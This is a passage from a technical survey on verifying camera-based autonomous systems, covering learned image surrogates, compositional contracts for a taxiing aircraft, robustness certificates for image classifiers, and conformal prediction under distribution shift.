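| Road, colour | GAN (Cai and colleagues) | 3,860,000 | 0.489 | 0.191 |
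| Road, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 | 0.118 |

The runway is a simple scene, and every surrogate reproduces it fairly well. On the road, the GANs get the average brightness right but lose the scene's structure. The only braking proof that covers all 10,000 cells uses the grey GAN, which has the lowest similarity in the table. Akinwande and colleagues measured how faithful their grey world model is, but the only world model they used for verification was the colour one.

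The comparison may somewhat overstate the world models' advantage. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, so their GANs may have learned from a different simulated road or camera position. The colour world model also received the true altitude of the sun for each test image, while the GANs had no input for it. The pixel errors of the two grey surrogates differ by only about 10%, a much smaller gap than their similarity scores suggest.

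The colour proof also required a change to the controller. The original version estimates distance with an attention network, which is hard for verifiers to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network. In ten hours of computing, their procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only ten with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were off by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one. An engineer who wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate component.

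### From the surrogate to the real camera

Two gaps separate these proofs from a vehicle on a road: the surrogate differs from the simulator, and the simulator differs from the world. The similarity scores concern only the first gap. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and they name training on real camera images as a next step. They also cite a study of robot arms in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system. This supports using surrogates to look for faults, but it is weaker support for a proof, because a surrogate can reproduce many real failures and still miss a critical one.

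Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, tried to measure the gap between the learned model and the camera. Their surrogate has no latent variables and generates one image for each state, which keeps the reachable sets small. During training, they penalised it for wrong pixels and for images that made the controller act differently than it would on the original image.

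To measure the surrogate's effect on the system, they then started the original and surrogate systems from the same state, let both run, and recorded the largest difference between their states. They repeated this from many random starting states, sorted the differences, and picked a bound using a statistical method called conformal prediction. With 99 runs, for example, the difference in a new run will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded difference with a probability of at least 95%. Widening the reachable set by this bound turns a proof about the surrogate into a probabilistic guarantee about the original system.

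Widening lowers the share of starting cells that can be certified, and lowers it more when small errors grow quickly. Geng and colleagues tested three standard control problems. For a car that has to climb a hill, the method could certify 96% of the starting cells that succeed in simulation, and 94% after widening. The share fell from 93% to 65% for a swinging pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for a pole balanced on a cart. The pole may lean by up to 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, and the bound of 0.093 takes up almost half of that limit on each side.

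The "real" system in these experiments was itself a simulator, so the bound again covers only the first gap. In principle, the same method would work with a real vehicle, since it needs only recorded runs. But a new run must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so runs in dry weather give no guarantee for rain. Stronger guarantees also need more runs. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19, while a guarantee that the failure probability is at most one in a million needs at least 999,999, which brings back the problem of proving safety by mileage. A later version of the paper, which adds a braking system, certifies only the surrogate and leaves the statistical link to future work. Geng and colleagues also warn there that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

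*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of a place instead of training a generator for each controller. It uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Software can learn the blobs from ordinary photographs and then compute the view from any camera position. It projects each blob onto the image, calculates how strongly the blob covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

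Li and colleagues carry out these steps for a whole range of camera positions at once. This gives every pixel a lowest and a highest possible value, and every image from within the range lies between these bounds. Blending is the hardest step to bound. If the camera moves, different blobs may come to the front, and merging all possible orders can give an upper bound of white for a pixel that is never white. The method therefore compares blobs in pairs to find which can hide which. It can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

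A follow-up with the same main title, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), passes these sets of images to a network verifier. For a camera circling an aircraft, the method can determine the viewing angles from which a classifier is certain to recognise the aircraft. The set of images has a clear physical meaning, as with the sun's altitude, and a scene learned from photographs could represent an actual runway instead of a simulated one.

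The guarantee still applies to the reconstruction rather than to the real place. *QuantileGS* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using conformal prediction, a statistical method, to bound the colour errors of such reconstructions in new views. The method of Ji and colleagues is also open-loop, so it does not follow a vehicle whose steering determines what the camera sees next. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does address controllers, and computes image changes from the movement of individual objects, but it too is best suited to simulation and would need further guarantees for real scenes.

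A proof can also leave out images and assume only a limit on the error of the network's estimate, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does.

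## Perception without a definition of correct: contracts and whole-system requirements

The taxiing and braking proofs replaced the camera with a learned model of the images it might produce. Other methods leave out the images and analyse only what a perception network passes to the rest of the system. They do this because there is no pixel-level definition of "pedestrian", so a detector can't be proved correct on its own. Labelled test images don't provide that definition, because each label gives the right answer for only one image.

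In the 2017 version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the learned component "may be unnecessary". An engineer can instead specify what the whole system must do, such as keep the car a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement is defined in terms of positions, not pixels or a network. The detector's mistakes then matter only if they bring the car too close to something. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may be harmless if the car would brake for either, but missing the pedestrian for two seconds may be fatal.

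Checking the requirement, though, depends on knowing where the objects are. Engineers can check it in a simulator, which has exact positions. A car on the road has only its sensors and detector to locate them, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the check will not show that the car has come too close.

### Searching for the errors that matter

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, turned this idea into a search for counterexamples. Their main test case is a simulated braking system that must not hit a stationary car ahead. The braking car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier to recognise the car ahead. The search has five steps:

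1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier and record the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Select the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty. From every other start, the car either stops or crashes with both classifiers.
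4. Search for pictures that fit this region and that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the system with the real classifier and these pictures, and check whether the car crashes.

Doing the fourth step pixel by pixel would be impractical, so the team varied three features of a picture of a desert road: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tried 1,000 combinations on each of two well-known classifiers. One, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes. The braking car crashed when it started at 27 mph from 45 metres away, with the other car in the middle and the picture dim. When the team moved the other car to the side, where AlexNet recognised it, the system avoided the collision from the same speed and distance.

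Other mistakes did no harm. The second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but the braking system doesn't use the classifier at that distance. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this as an error like any other.

The procedure can find failures but cannot prove there are none, because it samples only a limited number of starts and pictures. The region of uncertainty may also be too small, because a classifier that is wrong only at certain moments could do more harm than one that is always wrong. Dreossi and colleagues say that we cannot expect to prove such systems correct in general, since they may contain components whose inner workings are unknown. They suggest that the same division could support a proof if a verifier replaced the simulations and a systematic method covered the whole region.

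*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for searches of this kind. The user supplies a simulated system, a requirement and a description of the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. VerifAI then varies the scene, scores how close each run comes to breaking the requirement, and can use the scores to choose the next scene.

In one simulated experiment, a car had to change lanes to get around traffic cones and a broken-down car. It began the manoeuvre when a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. A search with VerifAI found that the network missed the cones if the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided. Few engineers would have thought to test this combination, but the search could find it only because the team had let the broken-down car's colour vary, along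 with positions, orientations, speed and reaction time. The choice of features is again an environment model, and the search cannot reveal a danger that depends on a feature outside it.

### Dividing a proof between two components

To get a proof instead of a search, engineers of conventional systems write a contract for each component, stating what it may assume and must then guarantee. The simplest rule for combining two components, M₁ and M₂, is:

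- M₁ satisfies the requirement P whenever the assumption A holds.
- M₂ guarantees A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the example of a car that must stop within 3 seconds when the traffic light ahead is red. They treat the brakes and vehicle as one component and an image classifier as another. The first component's contract is that the car stops within 3 seconds if the classifier outputs "red". The classifier's contract is that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red. If both contracts hold, the car meets the requirement, and nobody has to analyse the combined system.

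The contracts also show what happens if one component gets worse. Suppose the classifier may need half a second to recognise the light. The two contracts then guarantee only that the car stops within 3.5 seconds, so the engineer has to tighten the brake contract to 2.5 seconds.

The contract for the classifier still requires a mathematical definition of a picture that shows a red light, which was the original problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead group training inputs that are close together and share a label, then use a verifier to check that the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. The regions that pass make up the contract. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which take five numbers as input, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong advisories.

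This contract covers only inputs inside the proved regions, and it assumes that everything in a region should have the same label. Such regions would probably contain a tiny share of the images a car's cameras capture. In 2020, Seshia and colleagues wrote that there was still no theory of contracts for AI-based systems.

### The weakest assumption that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway

An engineer can start from the requirement, rather than the network, and calculate what the network has to guarantee. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for a taxiing aircraft that uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates position and heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

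The proof covers the controller and the aircraft's motion, but the camera and the network are outside its boundary. In the simplest version, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway and points left, straight or right, so the network can return nine different estimates. The controller responds to each estimate by turning left, turning right or going straight.

Păsăreanu and colleagues allow the network to return any of the nine estimates at every step, however wrong. This covers more than assuming the classifier is always wrong, because it includes every mixture of right and wrong answers. A computer works out all the sequences of states that can follow and finds those that break a requirement. It traces each one back to the last step where a different estimate could have prevented the violation, and forbids the estimate given there. The result is the weakest assumption,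 which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe and no others.

Their model implies the following limits:

| True state of the aircraft | Forbidden commands | Safe estimates (of nine) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre band, straight | None | 9 |
| Centre band, pointing left or right | Turning further the same way | 6 |
| Outer band, straight | Turning towards the near edge | 6 |
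| Outer band, pointing at the near edge | Everything except turning back | 3 |

Even in the most dangerous state, the network's estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the estimates "right band, straight" and "centre band, pointing right" are also safe, because the controller turns left in response to both.

Any network that satisfies the assumption keeps the modelled aircraft on the taxiway, with any camera and in any light. A complete assume-guarantee proof must also show that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible to prove. Engineers can test the assumption on labelled pictures, accepting every safe estimate, even an incorrect one. The team's industry partner uses the resulting conditions to help write requirements for the network.

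The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor, but a monitor in the aircraft has no access to the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. Its seven states match the seven combinations of band and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor derives the commands from the estimates, and the aircraft's position from the commands and a known starting point.

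This works perfectly in the model, where each command has one fixed result. A real aircraft can slip on wet ground or drift in the wind, so the calculated position would gradually become wrong, which is largely why the aircraft needs a camera. The method removes the camera from the environment model but makes the guarantee depend more on the model of the aircraft's motion.

The calculation scales fairly well. With 101 position bands, it reduced a model of 92,709 states to an assumption with 301 states in about 82 seconds. In the team's analysis, the aircraft never broke a requirement while the monitor was active, but the probability that the monitor would interrupt the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer. That probability rose much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. After an interruption, a fallback controller would have to take over.

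### Replacing perception with measured error rates

Under the weakest assumption, a mistake that happens once in a million pictures counts the same as one that happens every second. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by the same group, estimates how likely a violation is by replacing the camera and the network with measured error rates. The group runs the network on labelled pictures and counts how often it returns each estimate in each true state. These rates, together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability of a violation.

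Păsăreanu and colleagues used such a model, based on 11,108 pictures, to analyse their monitor. Its rates show how accuracy and safety can differ. When the aircraft is in the right band, the network reports this correctly 60.2% of the time and otherwise reports the centre band. When the aircraft points right, the network's estimate is "right" 51.6% of the time, "straight" 37.7% and "left" 10.7%. The model treats the two kinds of error as independent, so the probabilities of the three safe estimates are:

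- right band, pointing right (correct): 0.602 × 0.516, or 31%
- right band, straight: 0.602 × 0.377, or 23%
- centre band, pointing right: 0.398 × 0.516, or 21%

The network is exactly right in less than a third of cases but safe in about 74%. In the other 26%, the modelled aircraft breaks a requirement in the next step. These figures don't measure the risk to a real aircraft, because the centre band is more than 5 metres wide and the model lets the aircraft move from one band to the next in a single step.

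The rates are estimated from a limited number of pictures, so *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* also analyses chains with uncertain probabilities, which attaches a confidence level to the calculated risk. This accounts for the small number of pictures, but not for the possibility that they were taken in conditions unlike those the system will operate in.

### Bright and dark taxiways

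An average error rate can hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They measure separate error rates for each condition and treat a journey as a sequence of scenarios, each with one condition lasting a fixed number of steps. For each scenario and starting state, they calculate the probability of failure and the probability that the aircraft ends up in each possible state. These probabilities form a matrix, so multiplying the matrices for successive scenarios gives the risk of a longer journey. Calculating all the matrices for the aircraft took about 80 seconds, and multiplying them adds very little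 time.

The table gives the worst-case probability of a violation over two 20-step scenarios, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre band and pointing straight.

| Lighting | Probability of a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

An engineer who didn't separate the bright pictures from the dark ones would get the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Using it also assumes that the lighting changes at random from step to step, with the chance of bright or dark set by each one's share of the pictures in the data set.

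Even if nobody knows how the lighting will change, a general rule can still bound the risk. Suppose every scenario that starts in a state meeting condition φ has a failure probability of at most ε, and that an aircraft that doesn't fail meets φ again at the end. Then the probability of failure after k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved both assumptions for bright scenarios alone with ε = 0.01, so the risk is at most 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they needed ε = 0.306, which allows a risk of 67% after three.

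Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car that steers by lidar, with separate scenarios for left turns, right turns and straights. From similarly favourable starts, the risk of hitting the edge or running out of time was at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. An engineer might therefore allow the car to race only clockwise. The analysis assumes that the controller always knows which kind of track segment the car is on. They advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt", because both models are highly simplified.

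### Errors that last for ten frames

Within each scenario, the network's next estimate depends only on the current state of the aircraft or car. Two pictures of the same state therefore count as independent trials, even if they are almost identical and taken a tenth of a second apart. In reality, whatever caused an error in one picture will often cause an error in the next.

Suppose a car has ten camera frames in which to notice a pedestrian, and brakes in time if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of them. Two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 1% of frames. Detector A's errors are independent from frame to frame. Detector B misses the pedestrian in all ten frames in one encounter out of a hundred and in none of the frames in the other encounters, perhaps because some pedestrians wear dark coats.

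| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per frame | 1% | 1% |
| Misses all ten frames | 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |
| Misses at least one frame | 9.6% | 1% |

Over a million encounters, detector B causes about 10,000 crashes and detector A almost certainly none. Yet their error rates per frame are identical, so a model built from these rates would give both the same tiny risk. The last row shows that assuming independence can also make a system look worse than it is. If a single missed frame were enough to cause an accident, detector A would be more dangerous than detector B.

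Engineers can measure how long errors persist by recording them in sequences of frames instead of single pictures, and can add the causes of persistence to the model. Watson and colleagues add darkness, which lasts for a whole scenario and makes errors more likely throughout. But an expert has to identify each cause in advance and collect pictures of it. If nobody had identified skid marks as a cause, a skid mark that caused errors for several seconds would be counted only in the average error rate. The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every sequence of errors, but it gives no probability.

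Errors can also coincide across sensors. Seshia and colleagues list a related open question, which is when using two networks makes a system more reliable if they process different sensor data and each meets its own specification.

### One network from camera to controls

Except for searches that treat the whole system as a unit, these methods need a point between perception and control where an engineer can read, replace or restrict an estimate. An end-to-end driving network has no such point, because it turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Its inner layers probably encode information about other road users, but nobody has specified what the numbers in those layers mean.

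This system has no perception output, so an engineer cannot simulate it with perfect perception or count how often the network misjudges a distance. The mathematical rules for safe following distances are also hard to apply, since they take distances and speeds as inputs.

A contract could apply to the commands instead. This is easy in the taxiing model, because the nine estimates affect the aircraft only through three commands. An aircraft in the right band that points right must turn left, whether or not a network has estimated its position. But a monitor needs the aircraft's position to apply this rule. Past commands give a rough estimate of it for a while on an empty taxiway, but on a road they can't show where a pedestrian is.

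The car could carry a separate perception system to supply the missing positions, but the contract would then apply to that system, which has no definition of a pedestrian either. Developers could also train the driving network to output its estimates along with its commands. The commands might still not depend on the estimates, so the network could correctly report a pedestrian and not brake.

A whole-system requirement does not depend on how engineers divide the system into components, so tools such as VerifAI can still search a simulator for crashes. A proof would have to cover every step from the camera image to the car's motion, and would again need a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce.

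## Robustness certificates for image classifiers: what they say about new inputs

Most proofs about image classifiers establish local robustness, meaning that no small change to one existing picture alters the network's answer. Researchers call such a proof a robustness certificate, and a computer can produce thousands of them for many networks. But a classifier in use mostly receives pictures that weren't available when the certificates were computed.

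### One picture and its surroundings

Let x be a picture in which the brightness of each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. The ε-ball around x contains every picture in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A network N is locally robust at x if it gives every picture in the ball the same label as x:

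class(N(x′)) = class(N(x)) for every x′ with max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Suppose a network has only two labels, and a picture scores 6.0 for "pedestrian" and 3.5 for "cyclist". A verifier then bounds both scores over the whole ball. If "pedestrian" never falls below 4.8 and "cyclist" never rises above 4.5, "pedestrian" wins everywhere in the ball, and the picture gets its certificate. (A later section covers certificates that fail because of rounding errors.)

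This argument doesn't depend on what the picture shows. If the picture shows a cyclist, the certificate is still valid, and the network is wrong throughout the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a useless classifier that returns the same label for every picture and so gets a certificate everywhere. They also point out that a picture can have a certificate even after an attacker has altered it, because the certificate measures only the distance to the nearest picture with a different label.

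Researchers can avoid this problem on test pictures, because people have labelled them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts a picture as robust only if its true label has the highest score throughout the ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier can prove this. It may be too low, because loose bounds can leave a robust picture without a certificate (*Cascading Robustness Verification*, 2026). Attacking the network gives a figure that may be too high, because an attack can miss a harmful change. The gap between the two figures is often substantial, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025).

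Cullen and colleagues worry that users will mistake certificates for general security. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and as a way to end the cycle in which attackers defeat one defence after another. Both views can be right, because a network that changes its answer after an imperceptible change to an image has a fault, but removing that fault doesn't make its answers correct.

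The balls are also small compared with the distances between real pictures. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each test picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to its nearest neighbour. Even in the closest pair, at least one pixel differs by 0.33. If ε is 0.1, no test picture lies in the ball around any other, and a newly written digit would probably fall outside all 10,000 balls. Designers would like to check every ball that matters, but that set has no formal description, so they check the balls around test pictures instead. This gives no guarantee for the other balls.

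### From 1,000 test pictures to the next one

Statistics can extend the result to new pictures if the test pictures are a random sample from the same distribution. Mu and Lim treat MNIST as such a sample of handwritten digits, but add that, strictly speaking, it is a sample of digits written by American employees and high school students.

Suppose a verifier certifies 930 of 1,000 random test pictures with the correct label. The true share p among all pictures from this distribution could be lower, because the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. For n independent pictures, the probability that the sample share exceeds p by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% for 1,000 pictures gives

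t = √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

With 95% confidence, the network gives the correct label throughout the ball for at least 89.1% of new pictures. If a verifier certified the same share of 10,000 test pictures, this lower bound would be 91.8%.

This result combines 930 proofs with a statistical estimate, and it doesn't identify which new pictures belong to the 89.1%. A car could run the verifier on each new picture if it had the computing time, but without the true label, the check would show only that similar pictures get the same answer.

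The calculation also requires that developers did not use the test pictures to build or select the network, and that the pictures are independent, which frames from the same drive are not. If the 1,000 pictures are ten frames from each of 100 drives, and the frames from a drive always pass or fail together, the sample effectively contains only 100 pictures and the guarantee drops to 80.8%.

### When the new pictures come from a different distribution

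When the input distribution shifts, the probability that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, and correct labelling throughout the ball is one such event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same picture.

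| Total variation distance | Guaranteed share of new pictures |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 79.1% |
| 0.3 | 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 39.1% |
| 0.9 | None |

Suppose one in ten new pictures shows snow, which no test picture could show, and the other nine come from the old distribution. The distance is then 0.1, and the bound allows for the network failing on every snowy picture. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If a new camera gives every picture a slight tint that the old one never produced, the distance is 1 and the guarantee disappears, although the network may work as well as before.

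*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that handles the tint better. It adds random noise to the inputs and guarantees that accuracy falls by at most an amount that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is how far pictures have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The method can certify accuracy under shifts in colour because a slight tint moves each picture only a little. Snow on the road moves each picture much further, so the guarantee is weaker.

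With either measure, someone has to supply the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) calls it "impractical" to estimate the total variation distance without the densities of both distributions (formulas for how likely each picture is). Nobody has such formulas for street scenes. An estimate based on samples would need pictures from the new conditions, which don't exist if nobody has encountered those conditions yet. An engineer can still prove that at least 79.1% of new pictures are safe if the distance is at most 0.1, but old pictures alone can't confirm that the distance is that small.

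### Robustness for every input

Global robustness covers all admissible inputs, so it doesn't depend on a sample of images. The simplest version requires any two inputs that differ by at most ε to receive the same label, and no useful classifier can satisfy it.

Blending a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 in ten equal steps changes each pixel by at most 0.1 per step, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. If the classifier labels the two originals differently, the label must change at some step. The pictures just before and after that step differ by at most 0.1 at each pixel but have different labels, which violates the requirement for ε = 0.1. Smaller steps give the same result for any smaller ε. Every classifier that assigns more than one label therefore violates the requirement at its decision boundary.

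Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, get round this by using the network's confidence, which is typically low near a decision boundary. A standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. Athavale and colleagues consider two requirements for inputs x and y that differ by at most ε:

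- **Asymmetric:** if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ, then y has the same label as x.
- **Symmetric:** if the confidence at both x and y exceeds τ, then they have the same label.

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. If τ is 80%, this violates the asymmetric requirement but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version suits a system that rejects any answer below 80% and refers the picture to a person. Cullen and colleagues describe a related approach in which developers train networks to give no answer near the boundary, which leaves a gap of at least ε between regions with different labels.

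Unlike local certificates, such a proof covers pictures that nobody has seen. But it shows only that the network's answers are consistent, so a network passes even if it always returns the same label or its confidence never exceeds τ. The proof also does not show that new pictures are labelled correctly whenever known ones are. With ε at 0.1, it does not directly link any two MNIST test pictures, because even the closest pair is 0.33 apart.

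### Comparing two runs of a network

Verifying global robustness requires comparing two runs of the same network on two unknown inputs. The two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows why this needs new methods. For inputs between −1 and 1, interval bounds put y between 0 and 4. A verifier that bounds the two runs separately and subtracts the results can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 4, even if the inputs are almost identical.

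Tracking the difference between the runs gives a much tighter bound. If each input differs by at most 0.1, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron also differs by at most 0.2. The resulting bound on the difference in y is 0.4, while the true maximum is 0.2.

Athavale and colleagues built a verifier called TwoSafe that tracks these differences using sets that are more precise than intervals. The previous tool for confidence-based robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold, among those tested from 0.6 upwards, at which TwoSafe proved the symmetric requirement for ε = 0.001.

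| Network's task | ReLU neurons | Inputs covered | Lowest τ proved | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying particles | 80 | The whole normalised range of 16 inputs | 0.8 | 58 s |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 300 | Narrow ranges of distance and both speeds | 0.6 | 6,914 s |
| Recognising activities such as walking | 500 | The whole normalised range of 561 inputs | 0.6 | 11 s |

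The largest network was the fastest to verify, probably partly because its developers penalized large weights during training, which tends to help verifiers. When Athavale and colleagues raised ε to 0.01 for this network, TwoSafe found a counterexample at τ = 0.6, timed out at 0.7 and 0.8, and verified the network at 0.9. None of the networks they tested classifies images.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes image classifiers but verifies a different property. If two inputs differ by at most ε, a chosen output of the network must differ by at most δ. This property avoids the problem at the decision boundary, because the scores can change gradually even where the label flips. It also suits controllers such as cruise control, which should not react very differently to similar situations.

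The tool, SABRE, splits the problem according to which of the two runs gives a neuron the larger input. It tries a faster existing method first, and together they settled 319 of 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. On the image networks, however, the allowed inputs were only those within at most 12 of 256 brightness levels of one starting picture. The closest MNIST test pictures are about 84 levels apart, so a 12-level box around one of them contains no other. Although the property is global in form, these proofs cover little more for images than a local certificate does.

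### Who checks the description of unseen data

A proof that the network classifies new images correctly would need a description of those images. The description is D in Wing's formula D, M ⊨ P, which means that model M has property P on data D. Wing asks how anyone can trust that description. Writing it requires assumptions about unseen data, and these are likely to be the same assumptions people made when they built the model.

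Suppose a team collects pictures in a dry region, trains a classifier on them and describes the set of inputs D as "street scenes like these". A verifier then proves that the classifier works on D. If nobody on the team thought of snow, it is missing from both the training data and the description, so the classifier may still fail when it snows, despite the proof.

Wing calls this a "seemingly logical deadlock" and compares it with traditional verification, where people must also assume that the descriptions of the environment and the property are correct. The comparison is fair, but a description of all future street scenes is too large for anyone to check the way a programmer checks a one-line assumption about an integer.

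One of Wing's proposals is to check D separately, using statistical tools. Statisticians can compare the description with fresh data and reject it if the two disagree. This works best if someone other than the developers collects the data, in places the developers did not choose. But the check can reveal only errors that show up in the fresh data, so a description that is wrong about snow may pass every test if nobody has taken pictures in snow.

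Wing also proposes starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect, then refining it step by step. An engineer might begin with "dry roads in daylight" and extend this as evidence accumulates. Aviation standards use stated operating conditions in a similar way. Wing takes the idea from a technique in which a verifier analyses a simplified model of a program and checks any possible counterexample against the program itself. If the counterexample isn't real, the verifier refines the model and tries again. Street scenes have no complete program to check against, so someone has to encounter a missing condition, in a test or in use, before they can add it to the description.

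### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the section on cameras used to bound differences between simulated systems, needs no description of D at all. For a classifier, it replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled pictures that played no part in training, for example 999 of them.
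2. Give each picture a score for how poorly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, keep every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives a picture 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "road sign", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, and a car can brake for either.

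The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution, although a poor network produces large sets. It requires only that the new picture and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability at least 90%.

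This addresses the correct label, which a robustness certificate for a new picture cannot do. But the 90% is an average over all pictures, so results at night can be much worse, as with the pooled error rate for bright and dark taxiways.

Correia and Louizos describe exchangeability as hard to verify and often violated. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports that standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch of Australian electricity data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. All eight tasks spanned the same pandemic, but the share of prediction sets that contained the correct answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on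 another. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight, but the measured size of the shift was almost unrelated to the size of this fall. Lee's data were business tables rather than images, but the results show that detecting a shift is not enough to predict its effect.

Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign. It worked well for one family of models based on decision trees, but much less well for neural networks.

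Researchers have also tried to repair the guarantee by weighting the old examples. If new data differ from old data in a known way, an engineer can give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), calculating the exact weights requires knowing how much more or less likely each example has become, so the engineer again needs a description of the new data. Barber and colleagues instead fix the weights in advance, for instance by favouring recent examples. They prove that the guarantee weakens by at most a weighted average of total variation distances, the same unknown quantity as in the robustness calculation. Their bound can use the distribution of the errors instead of the raw data, which often makes the distances much smaller. For example, a tint that doesn't affect the network's errors would not weaken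 the guarantee.

Correia and Louizos's method needs only unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. The network computes a score for every possible label, so the score of the unknown correct label must lie between the lowest and the highest. They use these limits to bound the loss, averaged over all target probabilities, and choose weights that reduce it. A car fleet could use the method once it has collected pictures from the first snowfall. It doesn't help with the first snowy picture, and the bounds may be loose if nobody knows what kind of shift to expect.

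### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

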